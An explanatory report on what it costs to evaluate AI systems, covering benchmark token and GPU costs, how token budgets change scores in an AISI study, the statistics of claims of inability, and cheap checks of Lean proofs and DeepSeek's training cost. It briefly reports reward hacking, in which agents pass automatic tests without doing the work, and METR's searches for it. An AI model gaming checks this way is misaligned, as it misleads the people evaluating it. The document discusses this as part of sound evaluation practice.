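MLE-Bench is an agent test that also involves training. The agent enters 75 past data-science competitions and has 24 hours on an Nvidia A10, an older GPU, to build a model for each. One pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours, however cheap the agent's tokens are. PaperBench gives the agent 12 hours on an A10 to replicate each paper. OpenAI, which built PaperBench, also offers a version in which agents write the code but nobody runs it. That version costs about $4,200, less than half as much as the full one, but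 it doesn't test whether the replication works.

Researchers can avoid repeating training runs if someone does all the training once and publishes the results. NAS-Bench-101 used over 100 years of TPU time to train a large set of network designs, so others can now look up how well each one performs. A design outside that set still has to be trained.

Many of the published costs for these tests are partly out of date because they come from models that OpenAI released in 2024. MLE-Bench reports that o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million in one pass. Hugging Face puts the total cost at about $5,500, with $2,700 for GPUs at $1.50 an hour and $2,800 for tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. At those prices, the same tokens would cost $810.

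The table applies current prices to several older tests. For The Well, it uses the October 2026 H100 transaction price of $2.74 an hour and Nebius' list price of $4.50. The PaperBench estimate assumes that the agent's tokens have become cheaper by the same factor as in MLE-Bench.

| Test | Published cost | Same usage at late-2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | $20,000 (estimate) | $5,300 |
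| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | $1,600 | $430 |
| PaperBench, o1 (2024) | $9,500 | $3,800 |
| MLE-Bench, o1-preview (2024) | $5,500 | $3,500 |
| The Well, one design | $2,400 | $2,600 to $4,300 |

Token prices have fallen by a factor of three to four, so tests that use only tokens now cost much less for the same number of tokens. The Well has become more expensive because it uses only chip time, and chip rents rose in 2026. But a newer model may use far more tokens than an older one on the same task, so these figures don't predict what a test of Opus 5.5 would cost.

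### Does a more expensive run score higher?

The Princeton leaderboard includes pairs of agents where the more expensive one did no better. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171. With 300 tasks, the two-point gap in scores could easily be chance, but the ninefold difference in cost could not. On GAIA, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 scored 28.5% for $2,828, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686.

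The Mind2Web pair differ in both model and scaffold, so the comparison does not show which caused the extra cost. *Beneath the Surface* gives a cleaner comparison, between an original scaffold and modified versions of it. On one benchmark, the original scored 56.2% at $0.77 per attempt, and the best modified version scored 74.2% at $0.64.

Scaffolds can change costs by much more than that. The Exgentic project spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost, which Hugging Face attributes largely to the choice of scaffold. One reason is that many scaffolds send the model the whole history of its work again at every step. If each step adds a tokens to the history, the model reads this many tokens over n steps:

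tokens read = a × n(n + 1)/2

An agent that finishes in 10 steps reads 55a tokens, and one that takes 60 steps reads 1,830a, so six times as many steps means 33 times as much reading. The cost grows more slowly than the amount of reading, because developers charge less for text the model has recently read. The scaffold also determines how much of a web page or file the model sees, how often it retries after an error and whether it checks its work.

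The Princeton team wrote a general-purpose scaffold that cost less than the specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it usually scored lower. The best scaffold depends on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A tester who wants to treat both developers fairly has to pay to run both scaffolds.

The evidence on whether more reasoning improves results is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in 36 cases and found no improvement in 21 of them. But "high" for the Claude models meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is very little by the standards of late 2026. On Artificial Analysis' newest index, Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence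 Index v5 基准上线* (2026). More reasoning probably helps most on long, difficult tasks and is mostly wasted on easy ones. A tester can run a small pilot to see whether it helps before paying for the highest setting on every task.

### Why do frontier tests stay expensive when AI gets cheaper?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months, or from $300 to 40 cents per thousand questions.

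The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competitors push the price down.

Testing the newest models has not become cheaper in the same way. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, examined both trends with price data from April 2024 to late 2025. They modelled the price of running a benchmark like this:

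log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

β₂ is negative, because the price of a given level of performance falls every year. They estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold, somewhat slower than Epoch AI's figure for a different period and set of benchmarks. β₁ is positive, because at any one time a better score costs more. For the newest models, performance also rises from year to year, and the two effects work against each other. On SWE-bench Verified they roughly cancelled out, and the average cost of an evaluation rose 1.1-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond the rise in performance had the larger effect, so the newest models became more expensive to test even as any given score became cheaper.

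A new model may cost more to test because its price per token is higher. In 2026, running Artificial Analysis' full index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, against $4,970 for the earlier Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Humanity's Last Exam alone cost about $2,200, or roughly a dollar per question, although it is a static benchmark.

A new model may also use more tokens at the same price per token. Anthropic charged the same standard rates for Claude Sonnet 5 as for Sonnet 4.6, but the average cost of a task on the index rose from $1.20 to $2.29, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more per task and took about three times as many steps on some office-work tests.

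Finally, benchmark developers replace tests that have become too easy. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on the index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). In October Artificial Analysis (2026) released a harder version that added Terminal-Bench-Science and a new coding benchmark and dropped three older tests. The same model then cost $13.04 per task, 3.5 times as much. Outsiders can't reproduce much of the new index, because 60% of it relies on private questions or answers.

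A comparison between the Princeton leaderboard and GPT-6 Astra's run on Terminal-Bench-Science shows how the parts of the cost formula have moved.

| | Princeton leaderboard, 2025 | GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 115,000 | 11 million | 95 times as many |
| Average price per million tokens | $16 | $2.17 | 7 times lower |
| Cost per attempt | $1.84 | $23.80 | 13 times higher |

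The comparison is rough, because the tasks are different and the Princeton costs may not include discounts for text that a model rereads. But token use has grown so much more than token prices have fallen that the cost of testing has clearly risen. Token use has grown because agents now work on problems that take far more steps.

A tester can't avoid these costs by waiting. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Most of the improvement in capability for the price came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Someone who waits a year to check Anthropic's score for Fable 5.2 will probably pay nearly the full price, if Anthropic still offers the model. The improvement helps only a tester who is willing to use a different model, for example to find out whether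 any AI system can do a certain task.

Zhu also estimated that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by only about 40% a year, and he found no clear decline in the price per completed task. His index describes prices across the whole market, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so the two estimates can differ widely and both be right. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold estimate. That estimate also has a weakness, because developers can tune small models to do well on familiar benchmarks without making them equally good at other work.

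Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that the rising cost of evaluations and the falling price of capabilities are together a reason to test early. He estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. But if the price of a capability falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 in tokens today will cost about $770 next year and $60 the year after. By then many more people will be able to use the capability, including for harmful purposes. Testing early costs more than testing two years later, but it gives governments and companies time to prepare before that happens.

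### A small team's budget

Useful tests can cost less than this. AI4Math, a benchmark of 105 university-level mathematics problems written in Spanish, cost about $2,040 in total. Of this, $1,750 was prize money for a hackathon where participants wrote the problems, and $290 went on computing, mostly API credits. Each problem has a single final answer, so the models did not need long runs with tools, and grading was simple.

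The team also measured how many repeat runs it needed. Rankings from a single run were unstable, but averaging two runs removed most of the instability, and a third mainly narrowed the error bars. Eight attempts per task would have been excessive for ranking models, though testing how reliably an agent completes its work may well require that many.

The $2,040 does not include salaries. The team estimates that three full-time people could repeat the project in three to four months, so even at modest wages, labour would cost many times more than the tokens.

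## Can a test with too small a budget give the wrong answer?

It can, because an agent that runs out of tokens or time fails a task even if it would have finished with more. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents write practice tasks for training other models. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 on it with 45 minutes per attempt. The researchers could not tell whether it lacked the ability or the time, so they reran the same 24 tasks with 180 minutes per attempt, and the score rose to 0.541. The agent needed the extra time mainly to get the difficulty of its practice tasks right, which it could check only by running the other model on each draft.

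A claim that a model can't do something takes more testing than a claim that it can. One genuine success is enough to show that it can, but a failure may come from a small budget or bad luck. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Five failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 45%, because 0.55^5 is about 5%. A tester needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out one above 1%. Even then, the result holds only for the budget and scaffold used.

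Failures also tend to cost more than successes, since a successful agent can stop when it finishes, while a failing one may continue until it uses up its budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used a limit of 50 million tokens in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum of just under $60. At that maximum, 59 failures on one task would cost about $3,500.

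Successes need checking too, because an agent can pass the automatic test without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each of its software tasks six times, then has reviewers search for reward hacks and checks whether the model had enough tokens. When GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks close to the limit of its ability, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

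### The AI Security Institute's study

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from AISI, measured how much scores depend on the budget. They used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 took five tests: Terminal-Bench 2.0, the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, in which a second model marks medical conversations against doctors' criteria. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, for nearly 24,000 attempts in all.

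The study also used existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, again with five attempts per task. Ten models tried 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Five models tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. No model could read that much text at once, so each model replaced older parts of its history with a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The attempt ended early if a second model judged that the first kept submitting the same answer.

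From these runs, the team drew a curve for each model and benchmark. Let sᵢ be the final score of attempt i, usually 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. For N attempts, the curve is:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

On most of the benchmarks, S(t) is simply the share of attempts that had succeeded by the time they had used t tokens. An ordinary benchmark score is one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score. The team measured the remaining growth from the last doubling of the budget:

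g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, converts the result into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A score that rises from 60% to 63% in the last doubling gives a g of about 10. The team called growth weak if g was below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

### How much do larger budgets add?

The table compares the usual budget for each of the five main benchmarks with the budget used in the study. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the table uses the upper end. The last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

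| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

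HealthBench scores barely changed even though the token budget rose 625-fold. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and the models had no such way to check medical advice. Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly because the study raised that budget by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. Per tenfold increase in budget, Terminal-Bench scores rose more than Humanity's Last Exam scores, though a rate measured over such a short range is uncertain.

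The FrontierMath result is also uncertain. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems. These problems are public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports a much larger gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper starts from the top of the usual range, which is 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the 25% therefore comes from budgets that some testers already use. The blog's figure may still be more relevant to many published scores, because Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, with a median of only 15 minutes.

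Models did better in the cybersecurity tests when they had larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, and the success rates of all ten models on the capture-the-flag challenges were still rising at 50 million. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, an attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Some other benchmarks let agents spend far less than a person's work would cost. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr gives WeirdML as an example. A person would probably need a few hours for each of its machine-learning tasks, which would cost hundreds of dollars, but agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The post says benchmark developers often can't afford more. Raising the limit doesn't always solve the problem, because agents may stop before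 they reach it. On PostTrainBench, where agents have 10 hours on an H100 to improve a language model, several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

### Why do newer models gain more?

Older models often get stuck on long tasks because they lose track of what they have done or can't recover from a mistake. Extra tokens then only prolong a failed attempt. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right would almost never finish, but one that gets 99.9% right would finish 37% of the time. A budget large enough for all 1,000 steps would therefore help the second model but make almost no difference to the first.

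McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Between the oldest and newest models, reach rose by an estimated 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag challenges and 25 on Terminal-Bench. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens on the capture-the-flag challenges, but did not clearly need fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

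These gains make the budget more important, because newly solvable tasks tend to be harder and often need more tokens. Newer models also gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but hardly more on the other three benchmarks compared. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

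A fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is. AISI calculated time horizons on its cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

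### Do the higher scores reflect ordinary use?

The study's method may overstate what a user would get from the same number of tokens. In half of the main runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and on Humanity's Last Exam this nearly doubled the benefit of a larger budget, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Even without feedback, an attempt counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, so submitting more answers gave a model more chances to get credit. On this benchmark, models submitted about a dozen answers per question before they had achieved most of their gains.

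When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models kept their correct answers.

Whether feedback is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so scores with feedback are a reasonable guide to what a model could do in cybersecurity. Someone with a difficult question about history or chemistry usually has no one to tell them which of 12 answers is right. For that kind of use, the study's scores on Humanity's Last Exam are probably too high.

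Other parts of the method could make the scores too low. All models in the main experiment used one simple scaffold, and a specialised one might have produced higher scores. In runs without feedback, more than 90% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens would not have helped those attempts unless something made the model try a new approach.

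On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the same total budget among ten independent attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that in long runs, once an agent has summarised its history a few times, it improves no faster than it would by making independent attempts and keeping the best. Human experts in the same programming contests improved faster than that as they spent more effort.

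The curves may also exaggerate the difference between budgets. AISI read the whole curve from the same long runs instead of running a separate test for each budget. In a July 2026 note on capability metrics, METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows how many tokens it can use. A model that expects to have 10 million tokens may explore for the first million, whereas one with only a million might answer sooner. The score at 1 million tokens would then be too low, which would make the gain from more tokens look too large. METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

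Larger budgets can also produce false successes when scores are noisy. METR (2026) asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents ran many experiments, and their best time kept improving. But when METR retested the final versions from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, they were no faster than the starting version. Training times vary slightly by chance, so the best of many measurements is partly luck. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR's first measurements overstated these too.

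### More spending or larger tasks?

A model may use more tokens than its predecessor because it is working on larger tasks or because it needs more tokens for tasks of the same size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two by comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Longer tasks cost more whoever does them, so if the model's cost stays at 3% of the human cost as tasks get longer, the model is just doing more work. If its cost rises from 3% to 50% of the human cost, the model is succeeding by using more compute for the same amount of work, and a person would soon become cheaper if that continued.

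AISI's time horizons suggest a mixture of both. When the budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon rose about sevenfold, to 14 hours. The budget per hour of human work therefore roughly tripled, from 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million. Even so, AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60, while 14 hours of human work costs $2,100 at $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for skilled programmers. A test that stopped the model at 2.5 million tokens would have missed work that it could do for less than 3% of the human price.

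NanoGPT gave a less favourable result. METR estimates that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement, with agents doing better below it and worse above it. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the horizon at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Experiments on H100 servers made up about 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a better set-up could reduce this, but doubts that the agents would have achieved a much larger speed-up. More money would probably not have changed the conclusion that these agents, working alone, had only a modest effect.

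More inference compute also can't fully replace a better model, though it lets a tester get somewhat more out of a weak one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that scores eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget, and matching a model with ten times the training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute.

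### When can a tester stop?

METR's note treats an agent's score as a function of how much it spends. If the score levels off early, one result at a generous budget is enough. If it keeps rising, a single score is misleading, and the tester should also report how much each increase in spending adds. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so the number of tokens needed for further gains grows exponentially. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens if the trend continued.

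One way to choose a budget is to calculate the cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost no attempts succeed. The cost falls as the budget grows and more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending.

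That point is useful to someone who wants to use the model cheaply, but it can be too low for testing a claim of inability. In AISI's example, suppose tokens cost $1 per million and every attempt uses its full budget. Each success then costs $40 with a budget of 2 million tokens and $167 with a budget of 50 million. The smaller budget is four times as cost-effective, yet it would miss five-sixths of the successes. To find out what a model can't do, the tester has to keep raising the budget until the success rate itself stops rising. AISI therefore now tests models at several budgets, and is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

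In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also called for curves of performance against compute in place of single scores. Most publications don't even give the information needed to interpret a single score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources on how testers had run these benchmarks, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit. When one of these sources reports a low score, readers often can't tell whether the model was unable to do the tasks or had too little time.

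### What would it cost to test week-long tasks?

As models improve, testers need longer tasks to find their limits. By May 2026, METR considered its time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

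Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. In AISI's round numbers, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task.

Suppose a tester has 50 week-long tasks and makes five attempts at each, using 1 billion tokens per attempt, or 250 billion in total. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a market index that put the average price at $0.99 per million tokens in September 2026. At that price, the test would cost about $248,000. GPT-6 Astra's run on Terminal-Bench-Science cost $2.17 per million tokens, which would bring the total to about $543,000.

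The number of tokens is much less certain than the price. AISI describes the relationship between tokens and human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow in proportion to human time raised to that power, a task that takes a person a 40-hour week needs about 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task needs 5 million tokens, the week-long task would need about 66 to 200 million, well short of a billion.

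| 50 tasks, five attempts each | Tokens per attempt | Cost at $0.99 per million | Cost at $2.17 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long tasks | 5 million | $1,200 | $2,700 |
| Week-long tasks, exponent 0.7 | 66 million | $16,000 | $36,000 |
| Week-long tasks, exponent 1.0 | 200 million | $50,000 | $109,000 |
| Week-long tasks, AISI's round figure | 1 billion | $248,000 | $543,000 |

There is some evidence for both the lower and the higher figures. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and a model completed it with 30 million tokens. At that rate, a 40-hour task would need 60 million. But on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

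Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tester should therefore run a few week-long tasks and measure how many tokens they take before setting a budget for all 50.

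Five attempts per task would be enough to find many of the tasks a model can do, but not to show that it can't do a particular one. Ruling out a 5% success rate on a single task takes 59 attempts, all of them failures. For a week-long task at 1 billion tokens per attempt, that would cost about $58,000 at the lower price.

The tokens may not be the largest expense. METR usually measures the length of a task by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, so timing all 50 tasks once would cost $300,000.

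## Which claims can be checked cheaply, and which need a model to be trained?

The easiest claims to check are those about a single output that anyone can verify directly. If an AI system factors a large number, for example, a tester only has to multiply the factors. Mathematical proofs written in Lean are nearly as easy to check.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. No one could read all of it, but the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct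 the next day.

They could work this quickly because Lean separates writing a proof from checking it. A large, flexible program translates what the author wrote into a much simpler formal language. A small program, the kernel, then checks each step in that language against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel has several versions in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

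A week before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives the answers for the Riemann proof, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds figures from a public log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT.

| Question | Result for the Riemann proof |
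|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | It uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib and that Alpöge did not write |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 modules compiled, and a rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical file of 61.5 billion bytes |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that it does |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Every kernel accepted it, one of them in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |

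The last question matters because Lean has had bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes how two of Lean's ways of running code gave different answers about whether a piece of text was empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the first part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the programs used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

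The 28-minute check took about 37 processor-hours and no accelerators. For an earlier result, the cost of checking can be compared with the cost of producing the formal proof. In August 2026, before the 30-hour run reported in Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, a team of Claude agents formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents wrote about six billion tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that those tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, not counting the text the agents read.

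Compiling the finished proof from scratch takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Renting a server of that size costs several dollars an hour, so checking the proof costs tens of dollars, thousands of times less than writing it did.

### What a correct proof leaves untested

A correct proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 mathematical results. If its models had tried 1,000 problems, that would be a success rate of 71%, but if they had tried 100,000, it would be less than 1%. Checking all 706 proofs would not show which was the case. To measure the success rate, a tester needs a list of problems fixed in advance, as in a benchmark.

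The proof also contains no record of its cost or of failed attempts. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel on its September work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Lean would accept the same proof however little it had cost. Anthropic disclosed that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem broke down because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The six billion tokens appear to cover only the later, successful run.

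The amount of human help is harder still to establish. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he came up with the plan to combine two ideas and found the right setting for them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied a step he expected to astonish other mathematicians. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic says people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities. The company published excerpts from the agents' reasoning to support its account, but Claude chose most of them. A complete log would be much better evidence, and outsiders could go through it with very little compute.

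Repeating the Fermat run would directly test its cost and reliability, but each attempt could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the original used an internal model. The proof is now public, so a new run might copy it. Formalising a smaller theorem for the first time would be a better test. Anthropic researchers did this for Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions.

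### Can arithmetic check a training cost?

DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and said it cost $5.6 million to train. Many people found this hard to believe because American developers were spending far more. DeepSeek's technical report gave enough detail for a rough check of the figure without any AI chips.

The compute for a training run is approximately:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

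For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Only active parameters count, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses a different small part of its network for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

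6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with the same speed of arithmetic but slower connections. Dividing the operations by the chip-time in seconds gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10^24 / (2.664 million × 3,600) = 343 trillion operations per second

An H800 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used both kinds, so its chips' speed can be compared with either peak. They ran at 17% of the 8-bit peak, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. That is plausible, since Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak with its largest Llama 3.1 model.

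If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the chip-hours, the check would have shown that the figure was false, because each chip would have had to run well above its maximum speed. At full 8-bit speed, the run would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours, so the check can rule out only figures below that, which is about a sixth of the one DeepSeek gave.

This check also relies on DeepSeek's own figures. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but not the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it reported in the same number of chip-hours, the implied speed would be 34% of the 8-bit peak, which is still possible. If it had understated both tokens and chip-hours by the same factor, the implied speed would not change.

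The dollar figure also depends on an assumed rental price. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages of training, and priced them at $2 each. At $2.74, the H100 transaction price in October 2026, the same hours would cost $7.6 million.

The calculation can't measure spending on failed runs, salaries or data preparation. DeepSeek wrote that its figure left out earlier research and experiments, though many news reports treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers created about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with around 10^21 operations or less. That is one part in 3,300 of the operations in DeepSeek's final training run, and at the speed calculated above it would cost about $2,200 in rent. The other half needed more operations, but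 we can't infer how many from the size of the final run.

### How do researchers test a more efficient method?

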